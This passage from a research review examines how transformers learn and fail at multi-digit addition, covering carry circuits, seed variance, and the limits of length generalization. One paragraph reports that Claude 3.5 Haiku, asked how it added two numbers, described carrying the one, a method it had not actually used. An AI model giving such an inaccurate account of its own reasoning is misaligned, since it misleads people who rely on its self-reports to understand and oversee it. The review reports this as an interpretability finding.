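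The most direct evidence comes from patching experiments on four models, two trained on addition and two on both operations, with 6 and 8 digits. When Quirke and colleagues changed only the carry that decides a digit, that digit changed and the others did not. Similar changes that left the carry the same did not have this effect. When the researchers gradually shifted the carry signal from one value to the other, the answer digit switched abruptly at a threshold, so the model treats the carry as either 0 or 1.

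In these experiments, the trained models also followed the logic of the procedure more closely than its timing. In the idealized procedure, the model has resolved every carry by the time it reaches the equals sign. In the trained models, the resolved carry appeared only when the model was about to write the digit that needed it, which was two tokens later than expected at 5 and 6 digits and three tokens later at 8 digits.

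The researchers could not show that any particular head selects the deciding column. In models with 10 or more digits, the carry signal was too weak for probes to trace its source. Several results, including the tests that kept only the mapped components, come from a single seed per model.

### How much do the seed and the training data matter?

In an appendix on seeds, Quirke and colleagues compare the final training losses of 45 models and conclude that addition models are not sensitive to the seed, but the evidence is thin. The collection uses only four seeds, and they trained addition models from more than one seed only at six digits. All three seeds worked at that length, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%. A low training loss also doesn't predict how a model will handle longer numbers, as the ten FIRE runs of Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) showed.

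Subtraction depended much more on the seed. These are the models trained only on subtraction at the two lengths with more than one seed:

| Digits | Errors per million, one seed | Errors per million, another seed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3,889 |
| 8 | 1 | 487 |

The models in each pair had the same size and number of training steps. The appendix describes subtraction models' sensitivity as low to moderate, which seems too mild for differences this large. So even at a fixed length, the seed can determine whether a model learns an operation almost perfectly. The finding that all accurate models share a skeleton applies only to the runs that succeeded.

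The training data probably mattered a great deal too. The early models failed on long carry chains, so Quirke and colleagues altered 60% of the training questions to include more hard cases, mainly by changing digits so that more columns summed to nine, and left the other 40% random. Hattie Zhou et al. (2023) also found that models writing answers in standard order needed many long carry chains in training.

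Adding more carry chains to the training data made a one-layer model train faster but did not lower its final loss. Adding a fourth or fifth head didn't lower it either. The smallest model that improved substantially had two layers with three heads each. Quirke and colleagues don't report how a model of that size does when trained only on random sums, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the data and how much from the extra layer.

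### Heuristics and circles in large language models

Large language models learn arithmetic from general text, and they seem to carry it out differently. Most studies of them use numbers small enough to fit in one token, so the model writes the whole answer in a single step, a task quite unlike adding long numbers digit by digit.

Quirke and colleagues contrast their models with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, which combines stored number facts with rough estimates. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the answer is near 92. A parallel path gets the exact last digit from the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the two paths give 95. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

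Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found an even looser mixture in four models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J. They studied individual neurons in the feedforward layers. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of the correct answer, 158. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's performance. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a simple pattern of this kind, and they call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

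Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that these models represent a number partly as positions on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number a is at an angle of

360° × a / T

On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, the same position as 180°, where all the numbers ending in 5 are. Circles with periods of 2 and 5 give further information about the last digit, while a circle with period 100 and a straight line give the rough size.

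To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in only the circles and line for the right one. This had 86% of the effect of patching in the full internal vector. The description worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't fully capture how these models represent numbers.

The two accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups, each of which computes the sum on a circle with a particular period. Viewed alone, one of these neurons would look like a heuristic for, say, odd results, while its group carries out a step of the circular method.

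The model also uses these neurons to answer questions such as what month comes six months after August. It first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues patched the internal result of a month question into an ordinary sum, the model often wrote the number, such as 14. However, they had to make the signals ten times stronger than normal to steer answers by adjusting the circles directly, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute.

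Llama models seem to use much the same internal mechanism whatever form a sum takes. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that three of them share an arithmetic circuit across symbols, computer code and word problems. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) found that Llama-3-8B uses attention to gather the numbers in roughly the first half of its 32 layers. Switching off attention in the later layers barely affected three-digit addition.

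### Where large language models lose the carry

These models differ most clearly from the small specialized ones in how they handle carries. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which generate one digit at a time. Both behaved as if they used only the next column to predict a carry. In 147 + 293, the tens column sums to 13, so a carry into the hundreds is certain. In 147 + 255, it sums to 9, so the carry depends on the ones column, and the models often got the first digit wrong. Unlike the small models, they did not reliably resolve such cases.

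Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model guessing in these cases would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But their calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. A sum of nine comes up one time in ten, so guessing would be right about 95% of the time. The errors on uncertain columns are better evidence for the one-column account than the match in overall accuracy.

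A newer model, Qwen3-4B, seems to estimate carries on a continuous scale. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had it add three 10-digit numbers and studied its final layer. They define the carry potential of a column as

(sum of the next column down) / 10 + (sum of the one after that) / 100 + ...

Rounding this down to a whole number gives the true carry. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the potential with some random error and then rounds. Most of the errors did occur where the potential was close to a whole number, and the best fit put the standard deviation of the random error at about 0.05. Applied to the sums of two numbers above, this would give:

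| Sum | Potential for the first answer digit | Chance of a wrong carry |
|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 1.40 | Almost zero |
| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | 34% |
| 555 + 448 | 1.003 | 48% |

As the carry chain gets longer, the potential gets closer to a whole number and the model's output gets closer to a 50/50 guess. The small models avoid this problem by marking a column as uncertain until a lower column resolves it.

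Further tests point to the carry as the main weakness. Qwen3-4B got 86.3% of the digits right. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the column sum from the model's internal vectors and another to read the carry, then rebuilt the digits from the two. Using the true carry with the probe's column sum made 96.0% of the digits right, compared with 90.5% when they used the true column sum with the probe's carry. The probes could also correct between 30% and 44% of the model's wrong digits, so the vectors still held some of the right information when the model made a mistake. These results rest mostly on probes and visualizations of the final layer, and they don't show which components compute the carry.

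*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also found signs that language models handle carries separately. The models have different groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and these groups don't appear to contain the carries between digits.

A large model may use different methods for numbers of different lengths. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a single formula to how accuracy declines as numbers get longer. The formula fitted DeepSeek and Gemini Flash but not Gemini Pro. When the researchers told Gemini Pro to follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, its accuracy fitted the formula too. They suspect that without that instruction it uses different algorithms at different lengths, but they tested only its answers, not its internal computation.

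The contrast with small models may arise because general text seldom requires a systematic way of carrying. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) argues this from a small multiplication model trained with a space before each answer digit, and the model stores the incoming carry at that space. The explanation also fits the carry-heavy training data of Quirke and colleagues, who suggest that larger language models could in principle learn the same mechanism from suitable data.

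## What breaks inside a model when the numbers get longer?

Most of the circuits researchers have found in addition models work on numbers of the training length. A few studies have examined how a circuit behaves on longer numbers, or inferred from a model's errors what probably caused them. They found several different kinds of failure, and in some cases the model had already learned much of the right procedure.

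### A carry procedure that appears and then fades

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained small encoders, which write all the answer digits at once, on sums with a total below 1,000. All six two-layer models, each with different initial weights, reached perfect accuracy. They split the work in much the same way:

1. In the first layer, attention brings together the two digits of each column. The internal vectors then separate columns that sum to ten or more from the rest, with nine as a special case.
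2. In the second layer, a "decision head" helps to settle whether a carry arrives from the column below.
3. The final feedforward layer adds the carried 1.

Ablation supports this account. Without the final feedforward layer, the models still got about 90% or more of the digits right where no carry arrived. Where one did arrive, they got at most 14% right, and the wrong digits were short by exactly 1. Without the decision head, they always added the 1 where it belonged, but also added it in roughly half the places where it didn't belong.

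These models had no room for longer numbers, so Kruthoff trained new ones on numbers padded with zeros on the left, so that 345 became 000345. After training on three-digit sums, the new models solved only 10% to 15% of six-digit sums. One model solved about 20% after 500 passes through the training data but 2% after 1,000.

At epoch 500, this model's attention already paired the digits in all six columns, and one head passed carry information from column to column. The paper's main text says that every part of the carrying procedure was in place by then. But according to its appendix, the internal vectors separated the cases less clearly in the three new columns, and the final feedforward layer did not yet clearly add the carry, even in the familiar columns. With further training, the familiar columns improved while the attention patterns for the new ones deteriorated.

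Kruthoff does not know why this happened, but the padding is a plausible reason. In training, the three upper columns always contain 0 + 0, so a model can fit the data perfectly by always writing 0 there. The models used RoPE, and the two digits of a column are the same distance apart in every column, so a pairing pattern learned from the lower columns could easily extend to the upper ones. A model could then lose the pattern in the upper columns later in training without fitting the data any worse.

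A few long examples were enough to prevent the loss. Kruthoff trained a new model with 100 random six-digit sums added to the 150,150 training sums, and it reached 93% on six-digit sums. This model had not simply extended the three-digit circuit to six digits. Its attention patterns covered all six columns much more clearly, but it handled carries in a more scattered way than the three-digit models, and its final feedforward layer mainly helped it get digits without a carry right.

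In a separate experiment, Kruthoff took the original model at epoch 500 and trained it further on 500 six-digit sums. It reached 94% accuracy on six-digit sums and 97% on three-digit sums, while the overall size of its weights changed by only 0.2%. Kruthoff takes this as evidence that most of the procedure was already in the model. That may be right, but weights can change a lot while their overall size stays the same, and Kruthoff does not compare this model with one that had already lost the patterns.

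Decoder-only models benefited less. Even with 500 six-digit sums in the training data, their accuracy on six digits rose only to 59%, and their accuracy on three digits fell. None of these repairs counts as length generalization, and neither does the priming used by Jelassi and colleagues.

### A model that has seen every digit rule

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, ruled out unseen combinations of digits and carry as the reason a tiny decoder-only model failed on longer numbers. The model was trained on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 00 to 99, written in standard order, as in 49+07=056. The tens column of these sums covers all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, but the model failed on almost every three-digit sum.

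Shintani separated the difficulties by testing them one at a time. The first test used the same small sums in a three-digit layout, such as 049+007=0056. These are the average exact-match accuracies over five seeds, with three-digit sums that have no carry into the hundreds in the last column:

| Position encoding | Two-digit sums | Same sums, three-digit layout | Three-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|
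| Absolute | 92.0% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Absolute, trained on both layouts | 58.9% | 44.3% | 0% |
| Coupled by place value | 79.9% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Digit-aware | 42.9% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Symmetry-aware | 74.8% | 0% | 0.1% |
| None | 9.4% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

Only training on the new layout overcame this first barrier. The extra training data contained the same sums as the layout test, which weakens this result. The table mainly shows that no encoding carried the task over to a new layout without such training. The coupled and symmetry-aware encodings helped a little, raising the share of correct next characters in the new layout from 20% to 33% and 36%, respectively.

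Shintani used simplified versions of methods such as position coupling and abacus embeddings in a one-layer model with vectors of 16 numbers, so the comparison doesn't refute the successes of those methods. None of these models was fully accurate even on the two-digit sums, so some of their failures may come from too little capacity or training.

When both numbers are below 100, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 if it doesn't. Models trained on both layouts seem to have learned this rule. For 241 + 320, such a model would rank 0 above the correct 5 as the hundreds digit. Adding training examples aimed at this mistake reversed the ranking, but adding the same amount of duplicated old data did not. With the targeted examples, the models got the top two digits right in 31% to 69% of three-digit sums, up from at most 4%. But when those were right, both lower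 digits were right at most 8% of the time.

Shintani next compared extra data that taught only the upper digits, only the lower digits, or the lower digits in the context of the correct upper ones. The upper digits alone hardly helped, and the lower digits alone helped somewhat. The third kind of data worked best on every test, and in a larger model with two layers, it beat the lower digits alone for all five seeds.

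**Errors in the tens digit.** After this repair, when the larger model still got a sum wrong but had the top digits right, the tens digit was the only error 95% to 97% of the time. It tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. For nine of ten seeds, further examples aimed at this pattern improved accuracy on sums with a carry into the thousands.

Each cell below gives the accuracy of a control group followed by that of the repaired models:

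| Repair | Seeds | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry flag, one layer | 5 | 0% → 3.3% | 0.02% → 4.5% | 1.2% → 2.5% |
| Joining digits, one layer | 5 | 31.0% → 54.1% | 41.6% → 70.0% | 39.0% → 58.5% |
| Joining digits, two layers | 5 | 41.8% → 73.3% | 49.6% → 75.3% | 45.8% → 71.6% |
| Tens digit, two layers | 10 | 70.6% → 79.7% | 74.9% → 85.5% | 66.4% → 82.2% |

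The control group for joining digits already had 31% to 42% accuracy, far above the 3% to 5% reached by the carry repair. These models must have had other help, so the rows do not form one continuous series of gains. Shintani also applied the repairs in only one order. Each problem remained after the previous repair, but an untreated model may have all four at once. The evidence comes from answers, output scores and attention summaries, and does not include a full circuit.

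An ordinary transformer can learn a rule in the tens column without being able to use it in the hundreds column. Ito and colleagues' looped transformer, which had seen every individual operation, solved much deeper expressions because it applied the same step everywhere.

### The highest digits come first

Models may also learn addition in an order that doesn't suit longer numbers. In *Shattered Compositionality*, models trained to add four numbers learned the highest digit of the sum first and the lowest last. These included a model with 100 million parameters and a pretrained one with a billion.

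The explanation proposed there is that the model learns the simplest correlations first. A large hundreds digit in any of the four numbers makes a large thousands digit in the total more likely. But a single input digit gives no information about the units digit of the total, because the other three units digits are random. A units digit in the input becomes informative once the carry out of the units column is known. If the carry is zero, the column's sum is at most 9, so a large input digit makes a large answer digit more likely.

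To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit of each training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. Most of the lower digits then stayed near a 90% error rate, no better than guessing, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The random labels might have disrupted training, so they also restored the correct answers and removed only the training signal for the thousands digit. The three lower digits still stayed near 90% error.

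When multiplying a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the models instead learned the units digit early, while also learning the other digits from the most significant down.

These tests used numbers of the training length and did not examine circuits, so they don't show that the learning order causes failures on longer numbers. It could contribute, because a model that learns the leading digits of the answer first may come to rely on their usual position, which changes when the numbers get longer.

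The same study found that learning one skill can temporarily damage another. Models that compared two four-digit numbers first learned to use the thousands digit, then got worse at this while learning when to answer "equal", and later recovered. Kruthoff's model lost part of its ability on six-digit sums while improving on three-digit ones, and did not recover it.

### Slips on 100-digit sums

The best long-addition models fail in a less systematic way. Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) examined their FIRE models' wrong answers on 100-digit sums, excluding the two failed runs, and found that more than 90% had only one wrong digit. Averaged over the runs, the errors were spread across all positions, although some checkpoints made more errors at particular positions. Models with other position encodings tended to misidentify where the sum began or ended.

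Independent random errors would produce a similar pattern in a good run. If a model gets 80% of long sums entirely right and its errors are independent, about 89% of its wrong answers will have only one wrong digit. At 50% accuracy, the figure is 69%. The error analysis combines runs of very different quality, so it can't show whether the errors were independent.

The single-digit errors are also evidence about how these models handle carries. If a model recovers each carry from the digit it just wrote, a random wrong digit would give the wrong carry about 37% of the time, and the next digit would usually be wrong too. Few errors spread this way, so the wrong digits may mostly be close to the correct ones, or the models may work out carries some other way.

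Errors were about equally common with and without a carry. Zhou et al. conclude that carries are not a major obstacle, though random sums contain too few long carry chains to settle that. They suggest the errors come from attention glitches, which are occasional failures to fetch the right token.

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) describes how such failures can arise in a one-layer, single-head model that looks up one item in a sequence. With absolute encoding, the lookup fails at the first position absent from training. With relative encoding, the model still selects the right token, but that token's share of attention shrinks as the sequence grows. If the right token gets 100 times as much weight as any other, it receives 50% of the attention among 100 tokens but only 25% among 300. If it gets 1,000 times as much, its share is 91% among 100 tokens and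 77% among 300.

The paper connects this dilution to the fragile results on long sums. The dilution could also help explain the differences between seeds. For example, the ratio might be large enough for 40-digit sums in two runs, but large enough for 100-digit sums in only one of them. Nobody seems to have measured this in the FIRE runs, and the theory covers a much simpler task than addition.

Length generalization also depends on how an attention head finds its target. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), models that looked up an item by matching letters stayed above 90% accuracy on sequences of up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, while models that had to use a numerical position barely generalized to longer sequences. This is consistent with the large benefit of index hints, which also rely on matching symbols.

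### Sharing attention heads with a longer task

A model that can already process long numbers for one task could use the same attention heads for another. Cai and colleagues looked for such reuse in the models they trained on short additions together with longer related problems. They ablated each of the 36 heads in turn and measured how much accuracy fell on each task, to map the heads that mattered for each. They also directly compared the attention patterns for addition with those for the related task, such as subtraction.

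During training, the gap between addition and the longer task tended to shrink as their attention patterns and maps of important heads became more alike. This link was absent when the longer task was just copying the first operand. In text-manipulation tasks, the gap correlated with similarity in the maps of important heads, but not with similarity in the raw attention patterns.

The copying result makes it less likely that both measures simply changed with training time. But Cai and colleagues compared checkpoints rather than successful and failed seeds, even though their seeds differed widely. They also didn't test whether making two tasks share heads, or preventing them from sharing, would change accuracy on long sums.

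*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) found a related pattern in Gemma-2-2b, a language model with 2 billion weights. The researchers ranked more than 79,000 internal connections by their importance for additions with different numbers of digits. Accuracy fluctuated more where the rankings changed more from one type of sum to another. This is again a correlation, and from a single model. A change of circuit could cause errors, but a model failing for some other reason might also produce unstable rankings.

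### Predicting unfamiliar behavior from familiar inputs

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* comes closer to addressing why runs differ. It covers 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training examples were consistent with two rules. Under one, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets; under the other, the brackets must also be properly nested. Training included no strings like `)(`, which has equal counts but incorrect nesting, and the models differed in how they classified such strings.

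The researchers looked for attention heads that tracked nesting violations on familiar inputs. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires, but only 68% of the models that did so had such a head. In a second experiment, 79 models turned statements into questions. Of the models with a telltale head, 76% followed the predicted rule, and 85% of the models that followed it had the head.

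Researchers can sometimes predict from a trained model's attention heads how it will handle unfamiliar inputs, without testing it on them. But the predictive heads did not always cause the behavior. When the researchers made all heads in the bracket models attend equally to every earlier token, models with one type of predictive head got better at applying the nesting rule. Those heads had been interfering with the rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it.

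The same ablation had large effects on unfamiliar strings but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6 percentage points on average. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models (0.24). In research on addition circuits, a head that seems unimportant on 40-digit sums could therefore matter a great deal on 100-digit sums, or even cause the model to fail. But the unfamiliar bracket strings differed from the training strings in structure and were no longer than them, so the method still needs to be tested on length.

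No published study appears to have compared the circuits of seeds that succeed on longer numbers with those of seeds that fail, using the same addition model. Quirke and colleagues compared many models, but only at the length each was trained on. Kruthoff's detailed account of the six-digit failure covers one model.

The ten FIRE runs would suit such a comparison because they had the same training data and were all perfect up to 40 digits. Researchers could measure how strongly each run attends to the correct digits in 40-digit sums and check whether this predicts its accuracy at 100 digits. Testing for a cause would be harder because different seeds can put the same step in different heads, so copying a head's output from a good run into a bad one may not work. Checkpoints from a single run avoid this problem. In Kruthoff's model, for example, researchers could copy the attention patterns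 from epoch 500 into the model at epoch 1,000 and see whether its accuracy on six-digit sums recovers.

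## Does fragility mean that the model has not learned the algorithm?

Nobody has yet compared the circuits of good and bad runs on long sums, so arguments about whether a model has learned to add mostly depend on its answers. "Learned the algorithm" can also mean several things:

- The model gives correct answers at the lengths in the test.
- The model uses a single procedure that would work at any length.
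- The training method reliably produces models that use such a procedure.

The spread among the ten FIRE runs of Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) is direct evidence that training is unreliable, but much weaker evidence about what the best run learned. If nine students out of ten fail to learn long division, the tenth may still have learned it properly. However, all ten runs were perfect up to 40 digits and some failed on longer sums, so a perfect score on short sums does not show that a model has learned a general procedure. Evidence that the best run learned one has to come from its performance on long sums or from its internal workings.

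The training curves don't answer the question either. With reversed digits, accuracy jumps suddenly during training, and Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) call this the "Eureka moment" when the transformer learns the right addition algorithm. But the jump occurred with every position encoding, and all ten FIRE runs reached almost the same low loss, so the jump can't mark the point at which a model learns a procedure that works for any length.

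### Many functions fit the short sums

D'Amour and colleagues compare underspecified training to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer 3 and 7 to 6 and 4. Similarly, training on sums of up to 40 digits does not determine what a model does with the 41st digit.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data reward the wrong solution. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors drew around suspicious lesions. The marks were informative in the training data, so a model that did not use them would have scored worse. We would therefore expect every well-trained model to have the same fault. When training is underspecified, a good solution scores as well as the bad ones, and the faults can differ from run to run. This is why they treat variation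 between runs, rather than a uniform drop in performance, as the sign of underspecification.

Short sums underspecify addition in this way, because a model that adds correctly at every length also gets a perfect score on them. But underspecified data can still make every run fail if training strongly favors one shortcut. Correct addition would have fitted the random training sums in Hattie Zhou et al. (2023) perfectly, yet every forward-addition run failed on long carries.

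The best-known example of the effect in language models is in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019). They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of the model. On familiar kinds of sentences, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

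The researchers then swapped subject and object. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model will get this wrong if it treats a sentence as implying any other sentence made of the same words. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. So even the best run had not fully learned the rule, although it looked good next to the others. The same could be true of the best run in an addition experiment.

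Later work on these 100 models supports the view that good and bad runs reached different solutions rather than better and worse versions of one solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low error separated by higher error.

### What slips, length limits and wrong carry rules predict

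A model may have learned the right procedure but make occasional errors when executing it. If these errors are independent and occur at a constant rate per digit, accuracy declines smoothly with length. Doubling the length squares the accuracy, so 98% at 100 digits becomes 96% at 200. If the procedure only works up to a certain length, accuracy drops sharply beyond that length. If the model has learned a wrong rule for carries, it makes errors on sums with long carry chains, regardless of how many digits the sums have.

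Slips may also become more frequent as the input grows. Raju and Netrapalli propose this for large language models in *A model of errors in transformers*. They assume that small errors in attention add up across the input and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the errors can point. With two directions, it simplifies to

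accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r n²))

where n is the length.

We can compare these explanations for a model that makes no errors on 1,000 sums of 40 digits. Its true accuracy at that length is then at least 99.7%, with 95% confidence. The first two rows below give the lowest accuracy on longer sums that would be compatible with this. The last two are examples of faulty procedures:

| Explanation | 60 digits | 80 digits | 100 digits | 100 digits, carry through every column |
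|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips at a constant rate | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Errors that build up with length | 92% | 77% | 60% | 60% |
| Procedure that stops working at 70 digits | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carries lost after four nines | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 0% |

Independent slips at a constant rate therefore can't explain any FIRE run that was perfect at 40 digits and fell below 99% at 100. Errors that build up could explain a moderate decline, but they don't explain the two runs with accuracy near zero well, although the formula gives a steeper fall if errors can point in more directions. An approximation tied to the training lengths seems the most likely explanation for those two runs.

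This agrees with the view in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that each model "firmly either knows or does not know" a concept. The main evidence for that view is that the runs form two clusters, though testing at a single length can itself create clusters.

The best argument that these errors are slips in execution comes from experiments in which the model didn't have to discover a procedure. Raju and Netrapalli gave three language models a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and asked for the first n moves. Accuracy still collapsed as n grew, following the curve their formula predicts. They got the same result on a task about choosing numbers from a list. Since the models had been given a correct procedure, their errors may come from carrying it out. But the formula is fitted only to the models' answers, and a model doesn't necessarily follow an algorithm in its prompt.

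### A cliff does not prove a length limit

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested the assumption that errors are independent on five commercial models without tools. In their simplest task, the model had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. Each letter could be handled alone, so the rule was the same for a string of any length. Yet as the strings grew longer, accuracy stayed close to perfect and then fell much faster than a constant error rate allows. They rejected independent errors for all 19 combinations of model and task, including addition.

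A mix of easy and hard strings can't explain this result, because the hard strings would fail first and the decline would slow down with length. The error rate per letter must therefore have risen as the strings got longer. Hou and colleagues attribute this to errors that influence one another, but they don't identify the mechanism. So a sharp drop in accuracy on long sums is compatible with either a procedure that works only up to a certain length or a general one that becomes less precise.

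Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside models with such a cliff. They trained language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects to give the order of the objects after each step, and found two procedures. In one, each layer combines neighboring stretches of the sequence, doubling the length covered, so seven layers are enough for 128 steps. The other starts with a shortcut, working out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which for three objects narrows the six possible orders to three. It then determines the rest.

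Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which procedure a model learned. Models that learned the shortcut generally did worse on longer sequences, so in this case the seed selected between two internal methods. Training models first to predict only odd or even also led them to learn the shortcut.

Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length, but their accuracy fell steeply beyond it. A model can therefore contain a procedure that would work at any length given enough layers, and still fail at lengths slightly greater than those it was trained on. Finding the procedure in a circuit at 40 digits would not guarantee that it works at 100.

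### Why random sums barely test carries

Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) found that errors were about equally common with and without a carry. This does not rule out a wrong carry rule, because random sums contain almost none of the carries that would expose one.

In the terms of *Biorthogonal eigenvectors of the Holte carry matrix and cascade-free enumeration* (2026), a column can generate a carry, propagate the one it receives, or kill it. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 45 sum to ten or more and generate a carry, 10 sum to nine and propagate it, and 45 sum to eight or less and kill it. A carry passes through at least k columns if one column generates it and the next k all sum to nine, which has a probability of

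0.45 × 0.1^k

For five columns, this is 0.0000045. A 100-digit sum has about 100 places where such a chain could start, so the expected number is about 0.00045. The exact figure is slightly lower, because a chain that starts in the last five columns has no room to pass through five more. The table applies the same calculation to the tests and training data of Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024):

| Columns the carry passes through | Expected chains per 100-digit sum | In 1,000 test sums | In 30 million training sums |
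|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4.5 | 4,500 | 26 million |
| 3 or more | 0.044 | 44 | 240,000 |
| 5 or more | 0.00043 | 0.43 | 2,100 |
| 7 or more | 0.0000042 | 0.004 | 19 |
| 10 or more | 0.000000004 | 0.000004 | 0.016 |

In random sums, 90% of carries come directly from the neighboring column, and 99% pass through at most one column whose digits sum to nine. About two-thirds of tests with 1,000 random 100-digit sums would include no carry through five or more columns. So when the researchers compared digits with and without a carry, nearly all the carries were short.

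The training data almost certainly contained no carry through ten or more columns either, so a model that lost every carry after nine columns would have fitted it perfectly. Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) chose plain random sampling because carries did not appear to be a major obstacle in their error analysis, but that analysis also used random sums.

Their models may still have gotten long carries right. The reversed models of Hattie Zhou et al. (2023) mostly passed a test with the longest possible carry chains. The FIRE models might pass it too, but results on random sums don't show whether they would.

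A wrong carry rule is also hard to detect in a graph of accuracy against length. On random sums, the expected number of long carry chains grows in proportion to the length, so accuracy declines slowly and smoothly, as it would if the model made rare, independent errors. Sorting the errors by the length of the carry chain would distinguish the two causes. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) did this for models that worked in different number bases. When the models had too little training data, they made errors on long carry chains, and in bases 8 and 16 their accuracy on odd inputs fell as the longest chain grew. The amount of data they needed also depended more on how carries travel in each base than on the length of the inputs. They needed less data in base 6 than in base 8, although numbers are longer in base 6.

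### Every network may fail at some length

A more skeptical position is that the question has no definite answer, because no real network adds correctly at every length. Hattie Zhou et al. (2023) don't expect perfect length generalization from any trained transformer. They cite training noise and limited numerical precision, and add that a model may learn a program that only approximates the right one. Their theory avoids part of the problem by allowing infinitely large weights, which let attention select a single token exactly, however long the input is.

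With ordinary weights, attention can't stay that sharp. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if the attention scores stay within a fixed range, every token's share of the attention must shrink toward zero as the input grows. If d is the gap between the highest and the lowest score, no token among n can receive more than

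e^d / n

The correction FIRE adds to the attention scores is also bounded, because it depends on a ratio between 0 and 1, so the argument should apply to the addition models. If so, even the best of the ten FIRE runs would lose its sharp attention at some length.

The practical limit depends heavily on the gap d. In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the average gap was 5.69 on one long input, so a typical head could not give half its attention to one token if there were more than about 600 tokens. At the model's largest gap, 14.78, the limit is about 5 million tokens.

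Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network to find the largest of up to 16 items. Averaged over ten seeds, its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. This decline has no apparent cutoff that would separate having learned to find a maximum from not having learned it.

The distinction is still meaningful despite the theorem. A computer also runs out of memory at some length, and we still distinguish a program that adds from a table of all sums up to 40 digits. To handle longer numbers, the program needs more memory, while the table needs new entries. For a transformer, the equivalent of more memory might be sharper attention. Veličković and colleagues sharpened the attention of their trained network without changing its weights, and its accuracy with 1,024 items rose from 53.8% to 57.7%. The gain is small, but sharpening would not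 help a model that had learned to write zeros after the 70th column.

Designers can also avoid the theorem's assumptions. It doesn't apply to attention that picks a single token or looks only at a fixed number of nearby tokens, or to networks that don't rely on the kind of attention it covers. Even if a network has to fail eventually, it need not fail at two or three times its training length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) trained models to track a changing state through up to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. Hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers, generalized almost perfectly on three classes of task. On the most general class, how far they generalized depended on the version of the model.

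### People make slips too

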